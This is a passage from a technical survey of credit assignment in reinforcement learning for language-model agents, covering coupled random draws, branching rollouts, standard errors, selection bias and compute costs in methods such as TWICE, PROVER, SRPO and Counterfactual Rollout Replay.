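This happens because a win rate gives no credit for ties, and the coupling changes how often the models tie. With pass/fail outcomes, the win rate minus the loss rate equals the difference in success rates under any coupling. Counting each tie as half a win therefore fixes the problem, and the models then rank A, C, B under both kinds of noise. The same applies to three candidate steps at a branch point.

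When the grader gives partial credit, comparing steps by win rate can mislead, even if ties count as half-wins. Suppose two steps each score 0, 0.5 or 1 with equal probability. A coupling could pair the first step's scores of 0.5, 1 and 0 with the second step's scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, respectively. The first step would then win two pairs out of three, although both steps have the same average score. Averaging the score differences, as D does, gives the correct difference of zero.

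Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested six Llama models on 500 user questions, with GPT-4o as the judge and ten random seeds. With independent noise, the 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed version of it were statistically tied for first place, with win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared noise, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the uncompressed model alone ranked first. The other four models kept their order. The researchers suggest that some apparent advantages in existing rankings come from the randomness of generation. That may be true, but shared-noise win rates also depend on the coupling, so differences in average score would be a safer basis for ranking.

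### Fitting the policy to the draws

Coupling requires a developer to store random draws, which are then easy to reuse. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000) trains policies by reusing draws. It draws m sequences of random numbers once, runs every candidate policy on those sequences, and searches for the policy with the highest average score. Because a simulator with fixed random numbers is deterministic, the search becomes an ordinary optimisation problem.

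The search may find a policy that does well on those m sequences but not on others. Suppose 100 candidate policies each have a true success rate of 50%, and their results are independent. If we test each policy on ten sequences, there is a 66% chance that at least one succeeds on nine or more and so appears to have a success rate of at least 90%.

How many sequences are enough? For one policy with scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that the average over m sequences is off by more than ε with a probability of at most 2 exp(−2mε²). For N policies, the chance that any of the averages is off by that much is at most N times as large. To keep it below δ, we need

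m ≥ ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives 185 sequences for one policy, 415 for a hundred and 876 for a million. The number grows only with the logarithm of N, so reusing draws across many policies can require few extra sequences. The bound holds even for a policy chosen after seeing all the results, if it is one of the N.

Ng and Jordan prove similar results for infinite sets of policies, with a measure of the set's flexibility in place of ln N. Under their conditions, the number of sequences needed grows polynomially with the length of the episode instead of exponentially. But a language model with billions of parameters is flexible enough to memorise a great deal, so these bounds guarantee little for it.

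A more serious error is to choose the agent's actions using future events it couldn't have known about. Suppose the museum's website has two copies, and in every episode exactly one of them, chosen at random, is down. The agent can't tell which, so any policy passes half the time. If a developer records the outages, tries both copies in each recorded episode and keeps the better result, the agent appears to pass every time. More recordings wouldn't help, because the developer would still pick the better copy separately for each one.

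The correct calculation makes the same choice in every recording where the agent has seen the same prefix, then averages the results. Picking the best choice separately for each recording gives an average at least as high as the best single choice does, and the difference is the value of knowing the future. The same mistake can arise unintentionally in training. If each question always comes with the same outage, the model can memorise which copy works for which question, and would then pass every training episode but only half of the new ones.

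Reusing draws across episodes can also invalidate step credit. The proof that TWICE is unbiased requires the later draws to be independent of the step taken, but once the policy has trained on a set of draws, its choice of step may depend on them. TWICE avoids this by using new draws for every episode. Surio and colleagues also suggest storing web tool responses so that both branches see the same page, but keeping them for only one training step. If they were kept for the whole run, the agent would train against a single version of the web.

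The remedy is to share draws within a comparison and replace them before the next update. Final tests should use draws held out from both training and checkpoint selection.

### Better differences and worse averages

A coupling that makes the difference between two outcomes more precise makes their average less precise. For any two outcomes,

Var(X + Y) + Var(X − Y) = 2 Var(X) + 2 Var(Y)

The variances of the difference and the sum have the same total under any coupling, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount. With success rates of 0.55 and 0.45, the best coupling lowers the variance of the difference from 0.495 under independent sampling to 0.09 and raises the variance of the sum from 0.495 to 0.90. The average of the two outcomes is half their sum, so its variance rises from 0.124 to 0.225.

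The effect is larger in bigger groups. If K runs share draws, and each has variance σ² and correlation ρ with every other run, their average has variance

σ² (1/K + ρ (K − 1)/K)

which never falls below ρσ². In the earlier example with mild and bad fault schedules, the schedule accounted for 36% of the variance in outcomes, so ρ is 0.36. Eight episodes that share one schedule then estimate the agent's success rate about as well as 2.3 independent episodes. If the schedule contains a serious outage, all eight may fail and make an easy task look impossible.

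Besides using success rates for step credit, developers report them, plot them as learning curves, and use them to remove tasks that seem too easy or too hard. When episodes share draws, the accuracy of these rates depends more on the number of different schedules than on the number of episodes. A developer who needs both step credit and an accurate success rate can estimate the rate from a few extra episodes, each with its own draws.

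### Standard errors for coupled runs

The usual formulas for standard errors assume independent runs. Applied to coupled runs, they can be wrong in either direction.

Suppose 100 pairs come from the best coupling of success rates 0.55 and 0.45. Treating the two sets of outcomes as independent gives the difference a standard error of √(0.495/100) = 0.070, so the gap of 0.10 looks like it could be chance. The correct method takes the difference within each pair and uses the variance of those differences. The standard error is then √(0.09/100) = 0.030, and the gap is more than three standard errors. Buffalo and colleagues give the same paired formula for epidemic simulations.

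Ignoring the coupling makes the standard error of an average too small. For example, an agent might run 24 groups of eight episodes, with one schedule shared within each group, and pass half the time on equally hard tasks. Treating the 192 episodes as independent gives a standard error of 0.036. With a within-group correlation of ρ = 0.36, the correct standard error is 0.068, almost twice as large.

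Pass/fail outcomes need extra care because only the pairs that disagree are informative. If two steps are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. Five disagreements would then all favour the same step 6% of the time, and six would do so 3% of the time. An exact test at the 5% level therefore needs at least six disagreements to detect a difference. When 10% of pairs disagree, getting six takes about 60 pairs on average, rather than the 36 given by the two-standard-error rule.

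TWICE may branch at several turns of one episode, and the resulting differences are not independent because each includes the same realised outcome. If that outcome was lucky, all the episode's credits are too high. A standard error for the average credit should therefore treat the episode as the unit, for example by resampling whole episodes.

To compare trained agents, Surio and colleagues resampled the test questions 10,000 times, keeping both methods' results for each question together. For both the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, TWICE's lead over the best tree method was significant on six of the seven question sets. The exception was Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions.

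This procedure accounts for the random choice of test questions, but it treats the three training runs per method as fixed. TWICE's average lead of 1.7 points is large compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.3 points for each method. Some individual results are less secure. On PopQA, the smaller TWICE model led by only 0.6 points. The test gives p = 0.003 because PopQA has over 14,000 questions, but retraining both agents might change a gap that small.

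Choosing the best of several steps requires a further correction, because the highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high. Nelson and Matejcik (1995), in *Using Common Random Numbers for Indifference-Zone Selection and Multiple Comparisons in Simulation*, give a procedure that allows for shared draws:

1. Choose the smallest lead δ worth detecting, and a confidence level such as 95%.
2. Run every option n₀ times. In each round, all the options share the same draws.
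3. Estimate S², the variance of the difference between two options, using all the options together.
4. Continue until there have been (gS/δ)² rounds, or n₀ if that is larger. Then pick the option with the highest average.

The constant g comes from a table and depends on the number of options, n₀ and the confidence level. For five options, 95% confidence and a large n₀, it is about 2.16. If the best option leads by at least δ, the procedure picks it at least 95% of the time. Detecting a ten-point lead among five steps would take about 61 rounds with the in-between coupling from earlier (S² = 0.13) and 231 rounds with independent draws (S² = 0.495).

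The guarantee assumes normally distributed results, so each "run" should be the average of a batch of pass/fail runs. It also assumes that the difference in results has the same variance for every pair of options. This is doubtful for an agent's steps, since two wordings of one query rarely lead to different outcomes, while two different queries often do. A more cautious method tests each pair separately and divides the error rate among the tests. Five options make ten pairs, so each test uses a 0.5% level instead of 5%. This method works for any pattern of dependence but usually needs more runs.

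Running 61 rounds at every training step is impractical. These procedures are more useful for choosing between checkpoints or training methods, or for checking a few important decisions.

### Errors that both branches share

Coupling reduces the noise from random draws, but it can't correct a grader that rewards the wrong thing. Suppose the step taken leads to a correct answer 55% of the time and the alternative 45% of the time. The alternative finds official-looking pages, and the grader wrongly passes 30% of the incorrect answers that cite them. The alternative's measured success rate is then

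0.45 + 0.55 × 0.30 = 0.615

The measured difference is −0.065 instead of +0.10. Sharing the draws makes this wrong estimate more precise, and running more pairs makes the agent more likely to learn the worse step.

A coupled comparison can mislead when the grader's errors depend on the step being compared. If the grader marked 10% of correct answers wrong at random, a difference of 0.10 in success rate between branches would shrink to 0.09 but keep its sign.

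A simulator with missing information causes similar trouble. Oberst and Sontag took 1,000 histories of simulated sepsis patients treated under a good policy, hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status, and learned a model of the disease from the remaining data. They then used this model to find a new policy. Replaying each patient's noise under the new policy suggested that it would do better than the original, as did two standard evaluation methods. In the full simulator, the new policy did much worse.

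The paired histories did help reveal the mistake. According to the model, about 10% of the patients had died but would probably have lived under the new policy. In one such case, the new policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model had no glucose data and had learned that patients whose other signs were normal usually went home once treatment stopped. Anyone who looked at the full medical record could see the problem.

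For a language agent, the equivalent is a snapshot that leaves out part of the environment's state. Suppose a search service allows four requests per episode, but the snapshot doesn't save how many have been used, so every branch starts with four again. The step taken has a success rate of 0.55, and the alternative's would be 0.45 with the correct count. If the extra requests raise the alternative's rate to 0.60, the realised outcome minus the branch outcome averages 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05, so the step gets negative credit even though it was better by 0.10.

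In this case the error affects only the branch, because the realised episode never went through the snapshot. Restarting both continuations from the snapshot would treat them equally, and the sign of their difference would probably be right again. But that difference would measure the step's value for an agent with extra requests, which may differ from its value in the original episode.

The replay test described earlier, in which a branch repeats the original step with the original noise, can detect many such faults. TWICE skips these replays to save computing time, but running a small share of them would regularly check the snapshots. The test can still miss a fault that matters only after a different step. In the example, the original continuation might never have needed a fifth request.

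This test can't detect a bad grader, which will give the same wrong score to the same text twice. Finding grader errors requires a second source of judgement, such as a stricter grader or a person. Coupling leaves less to review, because only pairs whose branches score differently produce credit, and these were 29% of TWICE's training pairs. Reviewing them would catch undeserved credit, but it would miss steps that deserved credit and got none because the grader misjudged one branch and the pair tied.

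## Which steps are worth branching from?

Branching from a step is informative only if the choice made there affects the outcome. In written reasoning most steps have little effect, and search agents seem to be similar. *CARL* measured this at 294 decision points from 70 questions. At each point it sampled alternative actions, then let the agent finish by always taking the most likely token. At more than half of the points, the choice of action made almost no difference to the reward. At about 10% of all the points, the reward had a standard deviation above 0.4 across actions. For a pass/fail reward, that would mean between 20% and 80% of the actions led to a pass.

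Suppose one step in ten matters and we can run ten branches. If we choose steps at random, nine of the ten branches will on average go to steps that don't matter. Those branches also add noise, because luck alone can make a branch end differently from the original episode.

Finding out directly which steps matter would take the very rollouts we want to save, so selection rules rely on cheaper signals.

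### The agent's own uncertainty

*CARL* chooses where to branch using *action entropy*, which it estimates by sampling several actions at a state and averaging their negative log-probabilities per token. The estimate is high when the agent spreads its probability over many actions. CARL branches next from the state with the fewest branches relative to its entropy.

Entropy was higher at states where the action mattered more. The reported effect size (a Cliff's delta of 0.42) means a randomly chosen high-impact state has higher entropy than a randomly chosen low-impact one about 71% of the time. In training, choosing branch points by entropy instead of at random raised the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 56.2 to 58.4. Random branching took more actions per question (91 against 82), so extra computation doesn't explain the gain.

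Entropy is still an indirect signal. An agent may have high entropy because it is choosing between two wordings of a query, even though both find the same page. It may also have low entropy at the step that ruins the episode, because it almost always opens the wrong passage there. Branching from that step wouldn't help much, since new samples would mostly repeat the mistake.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIPO*, found a much weaker signal in *surprisal*, the negative log-probability of the step the agent took. They scored each step by its surprisal, lowering the score if the step already had siblings. The correlation between this score and how much outcomes varied among siblings from the same prefix ranged from −0.05 to 0.11. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because one step's surprisal is a noisier measure than an average over several sampled actions, and outcomes from a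 few siblings are noisy too.

### Comparing successes with failures

GRPO already runs several episodes of each task, and differences between the successful and failed ones may show which steps are worth branching from. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model as a judge to compare them. Its method, PROVER, gives the judge one successful episode in full and short previews of the failed episodes, which the judge can search for details. The judge then picks a run of consecutive turns in the successful episode that may have led to its success.

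PROVER restores the states just before and just after the chosen segment, runs fresh continuations from both, and uses the change in success rate as the credit, rather than having the judge set it. This is VinePPO's estimator applied at only two boundaries. On average across household tasks, online shopping and question answering, PROVER achieved relative gains over GRPO of 9.9% with a 2-billion-parameter model and 7.1% with a 4-billion-parameter one. It also beat a version of GRPO with the same number of rollouts.

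PROVER adds the estimate to the segment's credit only if it is positive, which biases the credit upward. Suppose a segment has no effect, the agent passes half the time from either boundary, and we run four continuations from each. The estimated change averages zero, but replacing the negative estimates with zero raises the average to +0.14. Segments with no effect would therefore receive some credit, on average, when the judge picks them.

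Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*, use disagreement between actions, instead of a judge, to choose where to branch. Their method, TriGRPO, stores the successful episodes of the current task. When another episode reaches a state that a successful one also visited, but is about to act differently, TriGRPO starts a branch with the successful episode's action, and the agent then continues on its own.

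They prove that an action from a successful episode is, on average, at least as good as a fresh draw from the policy. The expected gain in success probability is

Var(Q) / V

where the variance is over the actions the policy might take. For the museum agent's two queries, with success rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the variance is 0.09 and V is 0.5, so the gain is 0.18. If the two actions are the same there is no gain, so branching only when they differ loses nothing. When they do differ, the average gain in this example is 0.36.

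The proof requires the two states to match in everything that affects the future, including what the agent remembers and how many moves it has left. Observations often repeat in simulated households, but two search agents rarely have identical transcripts.

On ALFWorld, TriGRPO reached 93.8% success with a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 72.9% for GRPO and 77.3% for Tree-GRPO, which picks branch points at random. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TriGRPO led Tree-GRPO by only 1.6 points. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of choosing branch points, because TriGRPO also trains the agent to imitate the borrowed actions and compares episodes with past results on similar tasks. The imitation can reinforce actions that succeeded by luck. In the museum example, one success in five comes from the worse query, and TriGRPO would train the agent to imitate that query whenever it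 was borrowed.

### Going back to the first mistake

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, ask the model to find its own mistake. They compare two methods, Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) and Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), which differ only in where they go back to:

1. The model writes its solution as a series of separate thoughts. It attempts the problem until one attempt fails.
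2. RRPO picks a random thought in the failed attempt. SRPO shows the model the attempt and asks for the first wrong thought.
3. The model writes four new continuations from just before that thought.
4. Training scores the four against each other and updates only the new text. Four ordinary attempts from the start of the problem receive the usual GRPO scores.

The failed attempt only determines the reset point and isn't training data. The four continuations are all fresh draws from the same prefix, so choosing that prefix because of a failure doesn't favour any of them. However, it shifts training towards prefixes that have led to failures.

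A theorem in the paper shows how much a perfect choice of reset points could save. A state is *improvable* if some action there has an advantage of at least τ, and p is the probability that a random state from the policy's own episodes is improvable. The theorem compares a learner that resets to random states with one that has an *oracle*, a test that always correctly identifies whether a state is improvable. Both learners try random actions and estimate the gain from switching to the best ones.

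With random resets, the guaranteed gain averages only τp per state, because most states offer nothing. With the oracle, it is at least τ. The number of samples needed to measure a quantity grows with its inverse square, so the two learners need

N₀/(τ²p²) and N₀/τ²

samples, where N₀ is the same for both. The oracle therefore saves a factor of 1/p², or a hundred if one state in ten is improvable. One factor of 1/p comes from no longer sampling useless states. The other comes from removing their noise, which would otherwise blur the estimate from the useful ones.

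The guaranteed improvement from each update is τ²p²/(8HR) with random resets and τ²p/(16HR) with the oracle, where H is the number of steps and R is the largest reward per step. At p = 0.1, the oracle's guarantee is five times as large.

These figures don't include the compute used by the oracle, which has to check about 1/p states for each one it accepts. If a check took as much compute as a rollout, the hundredfold saving at p = 0.1 would shrink to about ninefold. The theorem also covers only a single update and assumes a finite set of possible value functions that includes the true one. It shows why choosing states well can matter so much, but a language model looking for its own errors is far from a perfect oracle.

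Samanta and colleagues trained two models on 400 olympiad mathematics problems and tested them on ten benchmarks. SRPO had the best score of six training methods on seven benchmarks with Qwen2.5-14B and on six with OLMo-3-7B. These are four of the ten, as averages over three training runs:

| Benchmark | Qwen: GRPO | Qwen: RRPO | Qwen: SRPO | OLMo: GRPO | OLMo: RRPO | OLMo: SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
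| StrategyQA | 69.5 | 69.6 | 74.9 | 62.0 | 68.1 | 66.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.1 | 77.7 | 80.6 | 72.3 | 56.9 | 74.8 |
| Materials science | 29.4 | 37.5 | 39.3 | 51.3 | 37.9 | 55.9 |
| Physics | 26.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 | 42.3 | 33.9 | 54.5 |

These results are hard to interpret. On the olympiad problems themselves, Qwen scored 26.0% before training and 25.5% after SRPO, so the large gains came on subjects that were not in the training data. On three of the four benchmarks in the table, random resets achieved most of SRPO's gain when training Qwen but did worse than GRPO when training OLMo. Scores also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points for Qwen's physics result.

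The coding experiment gives clearer evidence. Samanta and colleagues trained the model on 383 programming problems and tested it on the same problems with different unit tests. SRPO reached a given pass rate two to three times faster than GRPO and finished with a higher one, while RRPO did about as well as GRPO. The improvement therefore came from choosing the reset point, not from resetting alone.

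To check those choices, Samanta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 mark the first error in each failed attempt. About half of SRPO's resets were at or before that error. The rest came after it, so the prefix still contained the mistake and the model had to recover from it. At least one of the four continuations was correct 28.7% of the time when the prefix was error-free, compared with 16.3% when the prefix contained the error.

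Problem difficulty may explain some of this difference, since a model probably locates its errors less accurately on problems it finds hard. An error-free prefix also isn't enough to make a reset useful. Resetting to the beginning always gives an error-free prefix, but it only produces another ordinary attempt.

### The square-root rule

The rules above don't specify how strongly to prefer one step over another. Surio and colleagues derive this for TWICE, their coupled-branch method. Suppose we branch at step i with probability qᵢ, and a branch there uses cᵢ tokens on average. If we branch, the step's credit is Dᵢ/qᵢ, and otherwise it is zero. Dividing by qᵢ keeps the average credit correct, because a step we branch from a quarter of the time gets four times the credit when we do.

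For a pass/fail outcome, the average of Dᵢ² is the discordance dᵢ (the chance that the two continuations disagree), so the credit has variance

dᵢ/qᵢ − (average of Dᵢ)²

The second term doesn't depend on qᵢ. We therefore want to make the sum of dᵢ/qᵢ as small as possible while keeping the expected cost, the sum of qᵢcᵢ, within the budget. Raising qᵢ slightly reduces the variance at a rate of dᵢ/qᵢ² and adds cost at a rate of cᵢ. At the optimum, an extra token must reduce the variance equally wherever we spend it, so dᵢ/(qᵢ²cᵢ) must be the same for every step. This gives

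qᵢ = λ √(dᵢ/cᵢ)

where λ is set to use up the budget and no probability can exceed 1.

Take three steps and a budget of 3,600 tokens. Step C comes late in the episode, so a branch there is cheap:

| Step | Discordance | Cost (thousand tokens) | Uniform q | q proportional to discordance | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.04 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
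| C | 0.04 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Sum of d/q | | | 1.10 | 1.37 | 0.90 |

The square-root rule lowers the sum by 18% compared with uniform branching. Making q proportional to discordance is worse than uniform branching, because it branches from steps B and C so rarely that the few credits they receive become very large.

The rule selects steps where the credit is noisy, which aren't always the steps that matter. With independent branches and a success rate near 50%, the discordance is about 0.5 whether or not the step has any effect, so the rule does little more than avoid episodes that are already decided. With shared draws, branches from a step that changes nothing mostly tie, so discordance is a better guide to importance. The rule also treats every step's gradient as having the same length. If the lengths differ, the expected squared length belongs under the square root as well.

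TWICE predicts discordance (whether a pair will disagree) from the question's success rate, the episode's outcome, and the turn's entropy, type and position. When one pair disagreed and another tied, the prediction is higher for the pair that disagreed 79% of the time. TWICE branches at 14–19% of steps on questions that the agent always or never solves, and at 52–58% on questions with mixed results.

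This selection raised the average score from 41.9 with uniform branching to 42.7. Most of that gain is possible without the full rule, since branching wherever two continuations of a prefix are likely to disagree scored 42.4. In an artificial search task with known values, the square-root rule reduced the variance by 30% with the same amount of compute.

### When selection depends on the outcome

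TWICE uses the realised outcome R to decide where to branch, but R also appears in the difference D = R − R′ that the branch measures. Without a correction, this reuse distorts the credit.

Take the museum agent's birthplace query, which leads to a pass 80% of the time from a prefix with V = 0.5. With an independent branch, D averages +0.5 when the realised episode passes and −0.5 when it fails. Over all episodes that is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.3, the true advantage. Now suppose we are mainly interested in failures, so we branch from every failed episode but from only a quarter of the successful ones. The average becomes

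0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0

An excellent query now looks worthless. The repeated museum search, with a true advantage of −0.3, averages −0.375.

With independent branches, this error shifts the credits of all steps at a given prefix by the same amount and multiplies them by the same factor, so it preserves their order. But the factor depends on V and is 0.925 at V = 0.9 and 0.325 at V = 0.1, so training would give promising prefixes almost three times as much weight as poor ones. If selection also depends on the step itself, the order can change too.

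*Inverse-probability weights* remove the bias. We divide each credit by the probability of branching, so the successful episodes in the example count four times and the average returns to +0.3. Surio and colleagues prove that this works even if the probability depends on the realised outcome, as long as it is set before the branch runs. The probability must also never be zero. If a rule always takes the six highest-scoring steps, for example, no weight can correct for the steps it never tries.

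The weights can add a lot of noise when the predictor is wrong. TWICE's lowest branching probability is 5%, which multiplies the credit by 20. The factor rises to 80 if the alternative finds the same documents, because TWICE continues only a quarter of those branches. If a step gets the minimum probability but its true discordance is 0.3, it adds 0.3/0.05 = 6 to the variance, far more than the three steps in the table combined. Leaving out the weights avoids this noise but brings back the bias, and in TWICE it lowered the average score by 0.7 points.

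*TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to choosing which alternative turn to continue. It scores each turn based on how much the turn changes the model's probability of writing the correct answer. When a turn lowers that probability, the method returns to the prefix, tries several new turns, and continues only one of them, chosen with probability proportional to its score. Multiplying the outcome by the candidates' average score and dividing by the chosen turn's score undoes this preference.

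Suppose the candidates are the museum agent's two queries, with scores of 3 and 1. The method picks the better query three times out of four, so the uncorrected success rate is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. Weighting the results by 2/3 and 2, respectively, brings the average back to V = 0.5. This correction works for any positive scores, so a poor score adds variance but no bias.

In training, TreeHCA uses a looser version that weights the original turn and the chosen alternative each by the inverse of its score. The method returned to this turn because the original had a low score, so the original gets a large weight. If the original scores 0.5 and the alternative scores 2, the original gets 80% of the total weight. The exact result doesn't cover this case, but TreeHCA had the best average accuracy among the methods compared on seven question-answering benchmarks.

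### Originals and fresh siblings in a growing tree

Selecting which steps to branch from can cause problems even when the selection ignores the outcome. Fu and colleagues studied trees that start with ten episodes per question. In each of two rounds, the method picks six steps, mainly by their surprisal, and samples a new sibling from each step's prefix. The original step and its new sibling share a prefix, but only the original was selected this way.

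In 1,536 such pairs, the originals succeeded 7.8 percentage points less often than their fresh siblings. The gap was largest for the highest-ranked step (11.1 points) and smaller for ranks four to six (5.0 points). On the scale that training uses for credit, the difference between originals and fresh siblings was −0.0756, compared with −0.0008 between two fresh siblings.

Fu and colleagues treat the gap as an error in the original's value and correct for it. They assume that the outcome varies linearly with the selection score and that the scores are normally distributed. The highest of 20 scores is then about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The method multiplies this by the slope from the previous batch to predict the gap, then subtracts the predicted gap from the original's value. The predicted gap averaged −0.105, somewhat larger in magnitude than the observed −0.078.

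But only part of the gap is an error. A step's surprisal depends only on the step and its prefix, so selecting on surprisal doesn't change how often a given step leads to a pass. If surprising steps pass less often, they are worse on average and should get less credit. The error is in the estimate of the prefix's value, V. Averaging one original and one fresh sibling equally underestimates V by about four points, which can wrongly reduce the credit given to earlier steps. Raising the original's value corrects the estimate of V, but it also removes a penalty that the surprising step should receive.

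With Qwen2.5-7B on multi-step questions, the correction added 0.38 points on its own and 1.80 points on top of SIPO's other two changes, for a final score of 46.58. The change that helped most on its own, adding 1.45 points, was rescaling the surprisal scores so that the penalty for existing siblings kept the same relative size during training. Each configuration was trained only once.

A simpler remedy would be to estimate V from the fresh siblings alone and compare the original with that estimate. This would need no extra rollouts, because SIPO already samples two fresh siblings at each selected prefix, at half as many prefixes.

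## Can branching repay its cost in long agent episodes?

Choosing branch points well matters because branching everywhere is unaffordable in a long episode. Suppose an episode has 50 steps and we start two continuations after each of them. The continuations after step 1 have 49 steps left to play, those after step 2 have 48, and so on:

2 × (49 + 48 + … + 1) = 2,450 steps

Running two continuations to the end of the episode after each step of a 50-step episode takes as many steps as 49 more episodes. For K continuations after each of T steps, the equivalent is K(T − 1)/2 episodes. A GRPO group of eight 50-step episodes would therefore need the equivalent of 392 more, and credit estimated from only two continuations per step would still be very noisy.

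Limiting each episode to a fixed number of branches keeps the extra compute proportional to episode length. A branch from a random step runs for about half an episode, so four branches add about two episodes' worth of steps, whatever the length. But four branches test 8% of the steps in a 50-step episode and only 0.8% of those in a 500-step one.

### What a cached prefix saves

A model has to read a prefix before it can continue from it. Servers can store the intermediate results of this reading in a *prefix cache*, so that several branches from one point don't repeat the work. In the example, the branches' prefixes total 2,450 steps of text, and so do their continuations. A perfect cache saves less than half of the time, because it removes only the rereading, and a model reads existing text in parallel but writes new text one token at a time. Every training update also makes the cache out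 of date, because the stored results depend on the model's parameters.

Branching still takes less compute than running the same number of complete episodes. Zhao and colleagues write the compute for a shared prefix as Cₚ and for one continuation as C꜀. K separate episodes then use K(Cₚ + C꜀), while K branches from one prefix use Cₚ + K C꜀. Eight episodes that split at step 40 of 50 take 120 steps instead of 400. If they split at step 10, they take 330, so testing early decisions takes more compute.

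A prefix cache does nothing for the tools, and the 2,450 extra steps could mean 2,450 more searches, commands or test runs.

### Saving and restoring the environment

Each branch also needs its own copy of the environment as it was at the branch point. Resetting the environment and repeating the recorded tool calls up to that point requires no new text from the model, but in the example it would add another 2,450 tool calls, and it works only if the tools respond as they did before. The alternative is to save a snapshot during the original episode.

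Files are the easiest part to copy. Many file systems can make a copy that shares its data with the original until one of them changes, so a hundred branches of a repository need little extra space. Running processes are harder because some of their state is in memory. If the agent has started a web server or a Python session, a snapshot of the files loses that state. A database may have some of its latest data in memory and some on disk, so the snapshot has to capture both at a moment when they are consistent. All parts of the snapshot must also come from the same moment, or the agent may find a file that its database has no record of.

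All this is harder with live websites and other outside services because the developer doesn't control their state. Parallel branches can also interfere with each other. If they share an email account, one may delete a message that another is about to read.

Li and colleagues dealt with these problems by restricting Counterfactual Rollout Replay to software tasks that they could make repeatable. They ran each candidate task's reference solution three times, with different random seeds and test orders, and dropped the task if any test result changed. This removed 6.8% of the tasks from one source and 9.4% from the other. They installed packages from a frozen copy of the package index. For the few tasks whose tests contacted outside servers, they recorded the responses and replayed them.

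The filter only checks the reference solution. An agent's own patch may run different code, with a timing problem that didn't appear in the three runs. Recorded responses have a similar limit, since branches are meant to act differently and may request a page that nobody recorded. Li and colleagues exclude tasks where this happens. That is reasonable for test suites but would exclude most web browsing.

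### Four branches per software task

In these tasks, the agent has to fix a reported bug in a code repository. It can view and edit files, run shell commands and tests, and submit its patch, with at most 50 actions. Hidden tests determine whether it passes. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 3,472 tasks, in groups of eight episodes.

Their method branches from at most four steps per episode. It scores each step by

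entropy × (1 + 0.6 × type)

where the entropy is the model's average uncertainty about the tokens of its tool call, and the type is 0 for reading a file, 0.25 for running a focused test, 0.75 for a shell command and 1 for an edit. Only steps with an entropy above 0.4 qualify. An edit with an entropy of 0.5 scores 0.80, so it comes ahead of a file view with an entropy of 0.7, which scores 0.70. At each chosen step, the difference D between the realised outcome and that of one independent branch replaces the GRPO score.

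In one episode, the agent had to fix a numerical-precision bug. At turn 3 it read the test file, found the relevant tolerance and later passed. In the branch, the agent read the documentation instead and failed, so the decision to read the test file got a credit of +1. A single pair is weak evidence, but it assigns credit to a specific early step, whereas GRPO would give that step the same credit as every other step in the episode.

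With 24,000 training episodes each, Counterfactual Rollout Replay solved 41.7% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and GRPO solved 36.4%. The branches made training much more expensive, however. It took 321 H100-hours (hours on one Nvidia H100 processor) instead of 188. Li and colleagues therefore let GRPO continue on the same eight processors until it had used as much time:

| Hours of training | GRPO episodes | GRPO success | Replay episodes | Replay success |
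|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 11,648 | 34.6% | 8,704 | 37.2% |
| 20.1 | 20,992 | 36.1% | 14,464 | 40.1% |
| 30.1 | 29,632 | 36.5% | 19,456 | 40.9% |
| 40.1 | 37,824 | 36.7% | 24,000 | 41.7% |

At equal time, the replay method leads by 5.0 points, and it was already ahead after a quarter of the time. This is the best evidence so far that branching can be worth the extra time it takes on agent tasks with many steps. The times include restoring, testing and waiting, and the scores are averages over three training runs.

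The table also shows that GRPO had nearly stopped improving, so its extra 17 hours of training with the same settings added only 0.3 points. Using larger groups, or replacing groups in which every episode has the same result, might have helped more. The comparison therefore shows that branching beats training GRPO longer with the same settings, but it doesn't show that branching beats the best use of 321 H100-hours.

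Individual branches averaged about 440 generated tokens, compared with roughly 3,200 for a full episode. Random branch points would be expected to produce much longer branches, about half an episode each. The selector's preference for edits may explain the difference, if edits tend to come late. Preparing and restoring the repositories added the most time, 36 seconds on top of GRPO's 100 for a batch of 64 episodes. Generating the continuations added 28 seconds, and running their tests added 6.

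### Credit or better examples?

A branch that does better than the original could also serve as a training example. Li and colleagues tested this with a control that ran the same kinds of branches but used them differently. If a branch passed where the original had failed, the branch replaced it in the GRPO group, and the method discarded all other branches. Each method had 48 H100-hours per run:

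| Method | Use of the branches | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 33.3% |
| Search-Select | Replace failed episodes | 34.4% |
| Counterfactual Rollout Replay | Credit for steps | 36.2% |

Using the branches for credit gained 2.9 points over GRPO, while a control that trained on the better branches gained 1.1. The control replaced only 12% of the episodes, so most of its branches had no effect on training. A branch that fails where the original passed is useless as an example, but it is evidence that the original step was good. The control doesn't represent every way to train on branches, though, since a tree method would keep all of them.

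Spreading the branches across steps also helped. With four branches per episode, placing one at each of four steps gave 36.2%, two at each of two steps gave 35.8%, and all four at a single step gave 35.0%. These are single runs, and Li and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.8 points between runs in their main experiments, so only the drop to 35.0% is large enough to take seriously. That drop fits the earlier variance calculation, in which adding baseline branches at one step soon stops helping.

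Most of the benefit came from the first few branches. In the main setting, one branch per episode gained 2.2 points, four gained 5.3 and sixteen gained 5.6.

### When branches become more expensive

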